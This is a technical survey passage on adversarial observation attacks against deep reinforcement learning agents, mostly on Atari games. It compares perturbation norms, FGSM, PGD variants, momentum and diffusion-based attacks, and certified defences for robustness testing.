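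The L-infinity attack halved many returns even at an epsilon of 0.001, but the L1 attack caused the largest drops at equal epsilon. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially to the L-infinity attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All the agents shared an architecture, so architecture doesn't explain this difference. But there were at most three networks per combination of game and training algorithm, so the difference could partly reflect which networks happened to train well.

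The nesting makes the ranking of the norms harder to interpret. The ranking shows that changing a few pixels a lot can do more harm than changing all of them slightly when both perturbations have the same L1 size, but not that L1 attacks are stronger at equal L2 length or equal visibility. Huang and colleagues recommended the L1 attack for cases where the change does not have to be imperceptible.

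In one of their Pong examples, the best L1 perturbation added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. If a ball covers four pixels of a preprocessed frame, adding a false one to all four frames changes 16 pixels, fewer than the 28 available at an epsilon of 0.001.

L1 perturbations also transferred well between agents trained with different algorithms, doing nearly as much harm as perturbations computed on the target itself for most combinations of game and algorithm. A likely reason is that a false ball would mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whereas faint noise over the whole image exploits details of one network. But transfer can fail. In the Pong tests of *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute with a different architecture left four agents with average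 scores between 18.4 and 20.3, close to their clean scores.

### What each norm allows in a game image

Most of an Atari frame is flat background, and the objects that matter may cover only a few pixels. The next table shows how many grey levels an attacker could change every pixel of a four-pixel object by, in one frame of the stack, using Huang and colleagues' budgets.

| Epsilon | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
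|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 | 21 | Full range |
| 1/255 | 1 | 84 | Full range |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 214 | Full range |

At these budgets, an L-infinity attacker cannot hide the ball or draw a new one. It adds a faint pattern that the network responds to, but the picture still shows the same scene. An L1 attacker can add or remove small objects at every epsilon in the table. An L2 attacker can only tint a small object at an epsilon of 0.001, but at 0.01 it can make a bright ball disappear against a dark background.

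The L2 budgets in recent work are big enough to allow large changes to a few pixels. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (AAT) limits the L2 length to 1.5 on Atari stacks of 84 by 84 by 4 and describes the resulting perturbations as imperceptible. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as seems likely, a limit of 1.5 spread evenly moves each value by 2.3 grey levels, which would be hard to see. The same limit also allows a change of 191 grey levels in each of four pixels. AAT may well produce faint perturbations, since its training also penalises the L2 length, but the limit alone does not ensure that.

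Capping the number of changed pixels, whatever the size of each change, directly limits how many objects an attacker can draw. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) took this approach on six Atari games, with an attacker who could see only the agent's inputs and action probabilities. In Breakout, changing 0.01% of the input significantly lowered the performance of all four agents tested. That is about three values in a stack of 28,224, a tenth of the number allowed by the L1 budget at 0.001.

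The most influential pixels need not belong to anything important in the game. Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much Q-value the agent would lose by choosing its action from the altered image. This loss is zero unless the change to the pixel changes the chosen action. In RoadRunner, the sensitive pixels of an ordinarily trained agent lay in a part of the screen that the agent cannot visit. In BankHeist, some lay on the fuel gauge.

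Korkmaz divided the L1 norm of this map by its L2 norm to measure how widely the sensitivity was spread. If n pixels are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect, the ratio is √n, so squaring it gives an equivalent number of sensitive pixels. The table applies this conversion to the reported ratios. The defended agents were trained with Zhang and colleagues' L-infinity method.

| Game | Undefended agent | Defended agent |
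|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

In all four games, the defended agent's sensitivity is much more concentrated, so L-infinity training may leave agents exposed to attacks on a few pixels. However, Korkmaz's map only covers turning pixels black, one at a time. An L1 attack on the same agents would show whether they are vulnerable to such attacks.

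### What a norm leaves out

None of the three norms depends on where in the image the changes are. A bright spot beside the paddle may make the agent lose a point while an identical spot in a corner has no effect, yet both perturbations have the same size under all three norms. A perturbation can also have a large norm without making the game any harder for a person to follow. For example, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel changes pixels by large amounts along the edge of every object.

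The same budget can also be harder to withstand at some moments than at others. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an agent can recover even if it sees almost nothing. If the attacker corrupts its observations just as it crosses the bridge, it will probably fall, and no amount of training would help. They therefore adjust the perturbation size to the situation, so that the agent can always close a set share of the gap between its worst-case and normal returns.

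One experiment tested the adaptive training method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using the L2 version of the gradient attack. Agents trained at one constant L2 radius were robust at that radius but handled much weaker or stronger attacks poorly. Agents trained at randomly chosen radii were robust over a wider range, and agents trained with the adaptive method did better still. Adaptive training used a main radius of 0.3 with occasional attacks of up to 0.5, and the test attacks went up to 0.2.

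Those radii do not transfer to Atari. HalfCheetah's standard observation has 17 numbers, so a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.2, spread evenly, changes each by about 0.05. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over a stack of 28,224 pixel values changes each by about 0.0012, less than a third of a grey level. The robot's readings are also joint positions and speeds rather than pixel values. The finding that robustness at one radius may not carry over to another is relevant to Atari but would need testing there.

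### Attacks that look for the smallest change

An attacker can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action. The best-known method of this kind comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 work on image classifiers. In its L2 form, it searches for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a penalty that falls as another action overtakes the agent's favourite. The constant c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the perturbation small. Adding an L1 term gives a variant that changes fewer pixels for a similar L2 length.

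The search takes repeated gradient steps, so it is slower than FGSM. In AAT's timings on Pong, a method that uses the Carlini–Wagner attack took 12.8 milliseconds per perturbation, compared with 5.3 for FGSM. Both are well below the 67 milliseconds between an Atari agent's decisions.

The search gives a perturbation size for each observation without a budget chosen beforehand. If the smallest action-changing perturbations it finds for three observations have lengths of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, a budget of 0.1 is enough to change the action in two of them. These lengths are upper bounds on the true minimum, because the search may miss a smaller perturbation. The largest epsilon at which Fischer and colleagues could prove an action safe is a lower bound. If both methods use the same norm, the true minimum lies between the two bounds.

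A tester can't work out from minimum perturbation sizes how many points the agent would lose at a fixed budget. The action the attack causes may be as good as the original one, or the agent may have time to correct the mistake. A published figure such as "average L2 distance 0.05" therefore can't be compared with the agent's return under attack at an epsilon of 0.01.

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz used minimal perturbations to study what kind of change each agent is sensitive to. The attack had to change the action while keeping every pixel within 1/255 of its true value. On RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for defended agents had more broad, smooth patterns, while those for undefended agents had more fine detail. Defence training seems to have shifted the agents' weakness towards smoother patterns.

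Korkmaz also reports that the attack overcame the certified defence of Zhang and colleagues within its certified bound. A correct proof for an observation rules out every action-changing perturbation within the bound, so the attack can only have succeeded on observations without such a proof. An agent can have such observations even if it was trained for that bound. Calling an agent "certified at 1/255" can therefore mislead readers unless they are also told for what share of its observations the proof holds.

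A minimal perturbation can also be rescaled to test its direction at a fixed size. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed directions mostly with the Carlini–Wagner method, then scaled each to a fixed L2 length at which a random direction had no significant effect on the agent's return. A direction counted as harmful only if it lowered the return much more than random noise of the same length, so this test measures damage. Korkmaz also took the direction from one randomly chosen observation and added it to every observation in another episode, in another game, or for an agent trained by another algorithm. The harmful directions correlated strongly across observations, and in several cases across games. Defended and undefended agents also shared some of them.

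### Similarity measures and changes of meaning

Norms often stand in for how visible a perturbation is, which image researchers also measure in other ways. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in two images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. LPIPS compares the features that a trained image-recognition network detects in them, and a score of 0 means no difference.

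The least visible attack by these measures can differ from the least visible by a norm. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* compared attacks by SSIM and by mean squared error, which ranks perturbations in the same order as the L2 norm. An attack that generates its images with a neural network looked natural and had a high SSIM despite a much larger squared error. The changes made by a Carlini–Wagner attack were also well hidden despite a higher error. The paper's own attack, AAT, made the smallest perturbations.

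The same paper tested stealth by running automatic detectors on 1,000 observations from each attack. On Pong, one detector caught 83% of the observations from FGSM, 45% from AAT and 43% from the image-generating attack. A detection rate is a more practical measure of stealth than a norm, but it depends on the detector.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), also by Korkmaz, challenged norm-based tests with image changes that require no knowledge of the agent, such as small rotations and shifts. These changes were competitive with norm-based attacks in lowering performance, while staying perceptually closer to the original image.

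Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case against norm limits in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that norm-limited noise hardly ever changes what an image depicts, even with a large budget. In a driving simulator, an L-infinity attack at 15/255 covered the picture in visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were. A defence that removes noise can therefore recover the true scene and look stronger than it is.

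Their attack, SHIFT, generates a new image with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture over several steps. They train it on ordinary play so it learns which frames plausibly follow the recent ones. During an attack, they steer each step towards images that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. Another network, trained to reproduce clean frames, helps keep the result realistic. SHIFT-O continues from the true history and can, for example, remove a pedestrian. SHIFT-I continues from the false images the agent has already seen, building up an imaginary sequence of events.

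The comparison with norm-limited attacks used Freeway and an agent called DP-DQN, which cleans its observations with its own diffusion model. PGD is an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, and PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction of the perturbation. Scores are averages over ten runs. An ordinary DQN scored 34.1 without an attack.

| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | SSIM | LPIPS |
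|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 1/255 | 30.0 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD at 15/255 | 29.0 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| PA-AD at 15/255 | 29.0 | 0.589 | 0.237 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| Small shift of the image | 26.8 | 0.605 | 0.074 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

Raising the L-infinity budget fifteenfold lowered the agent's score by only one more point, while both versions of SHIFT did far more damage with much better similarity scores. This is strong evidence that L-infinity attacks alone are a poor test of defences that remove noise, but they can still be effective against undefended agents. Tekgul and Marchal's FGSM attack reduced an undefended Freeway agent's score to 0 at an epsilon of 0.01, whereas SHIFT-O left Sun and colleagues' undefended agent with 1.2 and SHIFT-I left it with 12.2. We can't rank the attacks from these scores because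 the two teams trained different agents, but the FGSM result shows that an undefended agent can fail completely without any change to what the image depicts.

Similarity scores can also miss changes to the content of a scene. SHIFT-O has a higher SSIM than PGD at one grey level, although SHIFT-O is designed to change the content and PGD's change is practically invisible. If a car vanishes from a Freeway frame, nearly all of the picture stays the same, so a measure that averages over the image barely changes. LPIPS also relies on features learned from photographs, and it is unclear how well those suit small grey images of 1980s games.

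All the norm-limited attacks in the table use L-infinity, so the results are weaker evidence about L1 and L2. Removing a small object is a large change under L-infinity but can be a modest one under L2. Sun and colleagues call an image realistic if its L2 distance to some reachable game screen is below a threshold, and they also use L2 distance to define how faithful the false images are to the true course of the game. They cannot list every reachable screen, so they estimate the first distance with a trained network. They use SSIM and LPIPS in place of the second.

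### Why testers still use norm limits

Anyone with the clean and attacked arrays can compute a norm and get the same answer. SSIM depends on settings such as the size of the comparison window, LPIPS depends on which network supplies the features, and a judgement about meaning depends on who makes it. To repeat a SHIFT test, another laboratory would need the same diffusion model or a similar one trained for each game. To repeat an FGSM test, it would need the agent, the loss, the pixel scale and epsilon.

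Norm limits also make proofs possible. Under L-infinity, each pixel can lie anywhere within epsilon of its true value. A program can pass these ranges through the network layer by layer and calculate lower and upper bounds on each output. If the lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value is above the upper bound for every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's choice. No comparable calculation exists for "every realistic frame with a different meaning", because nobody has an exact description of that set.

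Such a proof covers very little outside its own norm. A perturbation's largest single change never exceeds its L2 length or L1 size, so a proof for L-infinity at 1/255 also covers every perturbation with an L2 length or L1 size of up to 1/255. That is enough to change one pixel by one grey level. Huang and colleagues' matching L2 budget for a stack of four frames would be 0.66, which is 168 times as large, and the proof does not cover most perturbations of that length.

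Larger changes to the content of the image can defeat agents trained to resist L-infinity noise. On Pong, SHIFT-O reduced the score of Sun and colleagues' version of the Zhang defence to −21, the lowest possible. The defence was never claimed to withstand such an attack, but a reader told only that an agent is "robust" might expect it to.

The norm should therefore depend on the question being tested. L-infinity suits a test of sensor noise, a check on a certificate or a comparison with the many defences that use it. A limit on L1 or on the number of changed pixels is a better model of dead pixels, false objects and small overlays. L2 is harder to connect to a particular fault or attacker, because the same budget allows both faint noise and a missing ball. It is still a useful common scale for attacks designed under different norms, if the tester measures the L2 length of each perturbation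 as the agent receives it.

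## One gradient step or many

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean observation, and uses the whole budget in a single step in the direction the gradient indicates. An iterative attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Researchers now usually test defended Atari agents with an iterative attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), but "PGD" refers to several procedures that differ in strength.

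### The algorithm

Let x be the clean observation, ε the L-infinity budget and a* the action the agent would choose on x. If p is the probability of a*, the usual loss is J = −log p. The attacker picks a step size α and a number of steps K.

1. Start at x₀, which is either x itself or a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient g of J at the current point x_k.
3. Take a step: y = x_k + α sign(g).
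4. Project: move every value of y that is more than ε from its clean value back to the limit, then clip to the range from 0 to 1. The result is x_{k+1}.
5. Repeat from step 2 until K steps are done or the agent's action changes.

With K = 1, α = ε and a start at x, the result is x + ε sign(g), which is FGSM. Projecting onto the budget does not change this result.

For an L2 budget r, the step becomes α g/‖g‖₂, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation instead of clipping each pixel separately. If δ = y − x is longer than r, the attacker multiplies it by r/‖δ‖₂. For example, a perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so with a budget of 0.2 the projection shrinks it to (0.12, 0.16).

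Against a DQN agent, an attack can save computation by stopping at the first change of action, because the game receives only the action. If the agent samples its actions, further steps can still lower the probability of a*, so it makes sense to run all K steps.

Two coding errors can weaken the attack without any warning. The first is recomputing a* at each step. Once the action has changed, later steps push away from the new action and may restore the old one. The second is rounding to 8 bits after every step instead of only after the last. With a budget of one grey level and ten steps of 0.1, each rounding returns every pixel to its clean value, so the attack has no effect.

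### When one step misses

Suppose an agent has two actions and the attacker can change two pixels by u and v, measured in units of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Let the favourite action's lead in Q-value be

lead = 1 − u − 0.1v + uv

The action changes when the lead falls below zero. At the clean observation, raising either pixel lowers the lead, so FGSM raises both. But because of the last term, raising the second pixel lowers the lead only while the first is close to its clean value.

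| Attack | Path of (u, v) from (0, 0) | Final lead |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (1, 1) | 0.9 |
| Four steps of 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0), (0.75, −0.25), (1, −0.5) | −0.45 |
| Four steps of 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0), (1, −0.5), (1, −1) | −0.9 |

FGSM barely reduces the lead. Both iterative attacks recompute the gradient after one step, find that the second pixel's slope has reversed, and change the action. The attack with larger steps also reaches the best perturbation within the budget, while the one with smaller steps runs out of steps when the second pixel is halfway to its best value.

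In a real network, the slopes of the Q-values change mainly because units switch on or off as the input changes. Between switches, the Q-values are linear functions of the pixels. A larger budget lets the perturbation cross more switching points. When the budget is small, the perturbation crosses few of them, and FGSM is close to the best attack.

The loss adds a further bend when there are more than two actions. Its gradient is

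∇J = Σ p_b (∇Q_b − ∇Q_a*)

where the sum runs over all actions b. At the clean observation, this is a compromise between several rivals. As one rival gains probability during an iterative attack, the gradient turns towards it. FGSM has to commit to the compromise.

### What different papers call PGD

Madry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack on image classifiers in 2018. Their version starts at a random point within the budget and takes steps large enough to push pixels past the limit, so the projection has to bring them back.

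Work on Atari agents often uses a milder form of PGD. Fischer and colleagues define PGD with k steps as FGSM of size ε/k applied k times. Zhang and colleagues start at the true frame and typically set the step to ε/K, which amounts to the same attack. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) also starts at the true state but clips the perturbation to the budget after every step, so its formula allows larger steps.

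In *ACADIA* (2022), Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues compared attacks on Atari agents, with a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and a random start for PGD. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025), Duan, Zhang and colleagues attacked simulated vehicles with a budget of 0.1, steps of 2/255 and a little Gaussian noise at the start.

| PGD as used by | Start | Step size | Steps | Farthest a pixel could travel without projection |
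|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Clean | ε/k | 1, 4 or 50 | ε |
| Zhang and colleagues | Clean | ε/K | 10 or 50 | ε |
| Ali and colleagues | Random | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Duan and colleagues | Clean plus faint noise | 0.08ε | 50 or 100 | 3.9ε or 7.8ε |

With a step of ε/K from the clean frame, K steps can move a pixel by at most ε, so the projection never binds. A pixel reaches the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign is reversed in f of the K steps, the pixel moves K − f steps one way and f steps back, and ends at

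(K − f)ε/K − fε/K = ε(1 − 2f/K)

With steps of ε/K, a single reversal leaves a pixel's perturbation at 0.8ε when K = 10 and 0.5ε when K = 4. With steps of ε/4 and K = 10, the outcome depends on when the reversals happen, because later steps can make up for an early one.

| Steps with reversed sign | K = 4, step ε/4 | K = 10, step ε/10 | K = 10, step ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ε | ε | ε |
| The first | 0.5ε | 0.8ε | ε |
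| The last | 0.5ε | 0.8ε | 0.75ε |
| The first three | −0.5ε | 0.4ε | ε |

An attack reported at ε that takes K steps of ε/K may change many pixels by much less than ε, because steps cancel when the gradient changes sign. It can even do less harm than FGSM, which changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. Raising K reduces the distance lost to any one reversal, but doesn't increase the maximum change. For example, fifty steps of ε/50 follow the gradient more closely than ten steps of ε/10, but both can change a pixel by at most ε.

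Short steps limit the attack more when it starts from a random point. A pixel that starts at −0.5ε and should end at +ε must move 1.5ε, but K steps of ε/K move it only ε, to +0.5ε. If the starts are uniform and the signs never change, pixels end 0.75ε from their original values on average. The steps must add up to at least 2ε for every pixel to be able to cross the whole allowed range.

A tester who enlarges the steps also has to check the projection, because some published formulas omit it or appear to misstate it. The formula of Zhang and colleagues doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget and relies on the step size to keep it within bounds. With steps of ε/4 and K = 10, it could move a pixel by 2.5ε. The update equation in *ACADIA* also omits clipping, although the paper's diagram includes it. Without clipping, 20 steps of two grey levels could move a pixel by 40 levels under a budget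 of eight. The pseudocode of Duan and colleagues adds the clipped change to the already perturbed state. This is probably a misprint for the clean state, since the perturbation would otherwise keep growing.

### One, four and fifty steps

Fischer and colleagues ran the same attack with 1, 4 and 50 steps at an epsilon of 0.004. They had trained their defended agents against the one-step version. The scores below are averages over 15 games. In Boxing, the score is the agent's points for landed punches minus the opponent's.

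| Game | Agent | No attack | 1 step | 4 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Undefended | 33.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | Defended | 29.33 | 28.40 | 27.93 | 28.13 |
| BankHeist | Undefended | 222.00 | 17.33 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| BankHeist | Defended | 112.66 | 97.33 | 121.33 | 160.00 |
| Pong | Undefended | 20.20 | −21.00 | −20.73 | −21.00 |
| Pong | Defended | 16.73 | 16.20 | 15.87 | 16.80 |
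| Boxing | Undefended | 95.87 | 7.40 | −2.80 | 3.80 |
| Boxing | Defended | 93.27 | 62.87 | 70.33 | 66.93 |
| RoadRunner | Undefended | 9,407 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | Defended | 11,920 | 11,560 | 9,293 | 7,660 |

Three of the five undefended agents score at or just above the lowest possible value after a single step, so the table can't show whether more steps would make the attack on them stronger. Scores in the other two games, BankHeist and Boxing, could still fall, and going from one step to four lowers each by about three standard errors, which is probably a real effect.

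Attacks with fifty steps did no better than attacks with four, and in Boxing they did worse, again by about three standard errors. The loss measures how far the agent has moved from its highest-ranked action, not how much the replacement action lowers its score, so an attack can be better at raising the loss and still lower the score by less.

The gap between the defended RoadRunner agent's scores at 1 and 50 steps is smaller than its standard error, so the apparently steady decline as steps increase may be noise. The standard deviations are above 10,000. The rise on defended BankHeist is also within the noise. On Freeway and Pong, where scores vary less, the defended agents resisted the attack at every step count, so training against one step did not leave them vulnerable to this longer attack.

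Fischer and colleagues also tested agents that had trained while an attacker manipulated their observations. One of these, an otherwise undefended Pong agent, showed the clearest effect of step count in the experiment. It scored 20.46 without a test attack, −5.80 under one step, −12.87 under four and −13.67 under 50. One step left the agent's score high enough for additional steps to lower it further.

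The step count can matter far more at a larger budget. Ali and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 to attack agents trained with RADIAL, a defense from Oikarinen and colleagues. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that changed the action, followed by the average score.

| Attack on defended agents | Pong | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 28%, 20.7 | 47%, 0 | 91%, 247 |
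| PGD, 20 steps | 99%, −20.9 | 99%, 2.3 | 99%, 17 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 steps | 3%, 20.85 | 3%, 252 | 1%, 14,000 |

The Pong agent loses nearly every point when attacked with 20 gradient steps and a budget of eight grey levels, but a tester who ran only FGSM would conclude that it withstands perturbations of that size. In BankHeist, by contrast, FGSM brought the score to zero even though it changed fewer than half of the actions.

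PGD also had a random start in this comparison, but that is unlikely to explain the Pong result, because a 20-step attack that started from the clean frame lowered the score to −20.5.

### When extra steps find nothing

Zhang and colleagues attacked their strongest agents with 10 steps and then with 50, both with a budget of 1/255, and found that the extra steps caused no further loss. They also report the share of actions that they could prove would not change under any perturbation within the budget.

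| Game | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | Actions proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235.4 | 1,232.4 | 1,234.6 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

On Pong and Freeway, every action in the tested games is provably safe, so taking more gradient steps would not find a successful attack either. On BankHeist, nearly every action is provably safe.

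RoadRunner is the informative case because more than half of the actions have no proof of robustness. Some of these may be safe, since the proof method is conservative, and others may be vulnerable in ways this search doesn't find. If the 50-step run used the usual step of ε/K, it started at the same point as the 10-step run, used the same loss and covered the same distance. Similar results would then show that ten steps were enough for this search, but not that the actions are robust at 1/255.

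The search can fail if the gradient is zero. Suppose an agent's network rounds its input to whole grey levels. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the computed gradient is zero at every pixel, and PGD started from the clean frame returns it unchanged, however many steps it takes. The agent keeps its full score under this attack, even though a change of one grey level could still fool it. The attacker can avoid this problem by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient.

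Very confident agents cause a similar problem. When the preferred action's Q-value is about 17 above the next highest, the softmax rounds that action's probability to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The part of the gradient that would lower its Q-value then disappears, and at much larger gaps the whole gradient does. A loss based on the difference between the two Q-values avoids the softmax, so its gradient does not vanish as the gap grows.

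The Carlini–Wagner results above show that step count alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. The attack took 50 times as many steps as PGD and almost never changed a defended agent's action. It normally has no fixed budget, so the two attacks did not face the same limits. Still, reporting that the agent "survived a 1,000-step attack" would have been true but badly misleading.

The function that supplies the gradient can matter as much. Zhang and colleagues attacked a defended agent that controls a simulated hopping robot and scores 3,704 without an attack. The score stayed at 3,698 when they followed the gradient of the value estimate learned during the agent's training, but fell to 1,236 when they followed the gradient of a new action-value function they had trained for the attack.

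PGD can get stuck and miss a perturbation that would change the action. To check for this, the attacker restarts it from several random points within the budget and keeps the first result that changes the action. The starting points are random because runs from the clean frame would all follow the same path. If a single run succeeds on a given observation with probability 0.2, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

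For budgets above 5/255, Nie and colleagues ran several FGSM attacks with random starts in addition to a 30-step PGD attack. One uses a single random start. Another tries several and keeps the first that changes the action, and a third keeps the one that leads to the lowest estimated Q-value. These attacks cover more starting points than one longer run, but each FGSM run is short.

Restarts all use the same loss, so they don't help if the gradient is useless everywhere. Only a proof can show that no perturbation within the budget changes the action. Nie and colleagues designed a network in which no action's score can change by more than the largest pixel change. If the highest-scoring action leads by more than 2ε, it stays ahead under any perturbation within the budget ε, because its own score can fall by at most ε and another action's can rise by at most ε. A lead of 0.02 guarantees that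 the action stays the same for any budget below 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels.

On RoadRunner, their agent had such a guarantee for 99.98% of its actions at 1/255. It also scored 40,905 under ten-step PGD at 5/255, but that score is evidence of robustness only if the attack worked. The network sorts its values at every layer, which makes it difficult to train with gradients and might also hamper a gradient-based attack.

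### Momentum

A gradient that changes sign from step to step wastes part of the budget. The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), which comes from work on image classifiers, reduces this by adding up past gradients:

g_k = μ g_{k−1} + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁

and stepping along the sign of g_k. The factor μ sets how much of the past to keep. Dividing by the L1 norm gives each step's gradient the same total size, so a steep point on the path doesn't drown out the others.

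Suppose a pixel's scaled slopes over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. Plain PGD with steps of ε/4 moves the pixel up, up, down and up, ending at 0.5ε. With momentum at μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the pixel moves up every time and ends at ε. But momentum also slows the response to a lasting reversal, such as the one in the two-pixel example.

Ali and colleagues combined momentum with a random start. Their start randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each pixel, as in randomised FGSM (RFGSM), whereas PGD also randomises the size of each change. They call the combination miACADIA; it is in effect RFGSM with momentum (MI-RFGSM). Another variant, aiACADIA, replaces the sign with the Adam update rule, which adapts the step size at each pixel.

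For attacks that only try to change the action, none of this made much difference to the score. PGD already succeeded at least 99% of the time in all three Atari games, with or without the defence. On the defended Pong agent, PGD and miACADIA both brought the score to −20.9, and aiACADIA brought it to −21.0. The random start was useful in that case, since miACADIA, which uses one, changed 99% of the agent's actions, while MI-FGSM, which starts at the clean frame, changed only 75%.

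Momentum helped more when the attacker wanted the agent to take one particular action. Ali and colleagues chose a target action at random for every decision. On the undefended RoadRunner agent, PGD produced the target action 76% of the time, MI-FGSM 96% and miACADIA 98%. On the defended BankHeist agent, the figures were 78%, 88% and 90%. A targeted attack may have to push the agent past several other actions to reach the target.

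### Attacking the whole distribution

The most recent of these changes concerns the loss. An agent that samples its actions may have several good ones, and lowering the probability of one of them may simply shift it to another. Duan and colleagues therefore measure how far the whole distribution has moved, using the Bhattacharyya distance. With a finite set of actions it is

D = −ln Σ √(p_b q_b)

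where p_b and q_b are the probabilities of action b on the clean and perturbed observations. Identical distributions give zero. If two actions go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.07.

Gradient steps on this loss can't start from the clean observation, because the distance is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Distribution-aware PGD therefore adds faint Gaussian noise first. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with a loss that compares clean and perturbed policies, and solved it by adding noise at every step.

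Duan and colleagues tested the attack on three driving tasks with continuous controls, not on Atari. The table gives average rewards.

| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| FGSM | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| Distribution-aware PGD, 50 steps | 20.1 | 33.4 | 5.9 |
| Distribution-aware PGD, 100 steps | 20.0 | 33.5 | 5.4 |

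FGSM did more damage than 50-step PGD on all three tasks, likely because this version of PGD draws a new random action at each step to compute the loss, which makes the gradient signs vary by chance. If the signs were completely random, 50 steps of 0.08ε would typically leave a sensor reading about 0.55ε from its true value, while FGSM moves it by the full ε. The new loss lowered the score on Circle by eight points at 50 steps, and doubling the number of steps did not lower it further.

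The formula works for Atari agents that sample their actions, but the gain may be smaller. The cross-entropy loss can be computed without sampling when there are few actions and the network outputs a probability for each.

### Computing cost

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With K steps and R starts, the attacker computes up to K × R gradients per decision. Ali and colleagues timed their attacks on Pong using a two-core processor. FGSM took 6 milliseconds per perturbation, 20-step PGD took 94, MI-FGSM took 128, and the 1,000-step Carlini–Wagner attack took 716.

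They describe anything under 140 milliseconds as realistic for live use. But an Atari agent chooses an action every 67 milliseconds, so 20-step PGD on that processor would be too slow for a game running at normal speed. A graphics processor would probably make it fast enough. This time limit doesn't apply in a robustness test, because the emulator pauses until the attack is computed.

The time a tester spends computing gradients adds up over whole games. The next table assumes that a game runs to the limit of 27,000 decisions and that each gradient takes 4.7 milliseconds, the average for PGD in those timings.

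| Attack | Gradients per decision | Gradients per game | Time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 27,000 | 2 minutes |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 270,000 | 21 minutes |
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 starts | 500 | 13.5 million | 18 hours |

The steps of one run must happen in sequence, but separate starts can run as a batch, so ten starts may take little longer than one on a graphics processor. Stopping as soon as the action changes saves more. If one step is enough for 90% of observations and the rest need all 50, the average is 5.9 steps. A tester can therefore try FGSM first and use PGD with restarts only on observations where FGSM did not change the action.

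## How many frames are attacked

Epsilon limits the perturbation at a single decision, but a game of Pong can last more than a thousand decisions. An attacker who perturbs all of them would report the same epsilon as one who uses the same limit but perturbs only ten. To judge how strong the attack was, a reader also needs to know what share of decisions the attacker perturbed, and whether the attacker computed a new perturbation for each one or reused an old one.

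Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the limit on frames as a second constraint. At step t the agent sees

s_t + b_t δ_t, with b_t equal to 0 or 1 and b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where L is the length of the game and Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may perturb. There are 2^L possible schedules, far too many to try, so attackers rely on rules of thumb.

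A single budget can also limit both the size and frequency of perturbations. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), which perturbs actions instead of images, measures perturbations over a window of steps using a mixed norm that combines one norm within each step with another across steps. For Atari frames, one version would add up the L-infinity sizes of all the perturbations. Perturbing the input to 1,250 decisions by 0.001 each gives a total of 1.25, as does perturbing the input to 125 decisions by 0.01 each. These attacks could have very different effects, so the total is useful as a limit but doesn't measure harm.

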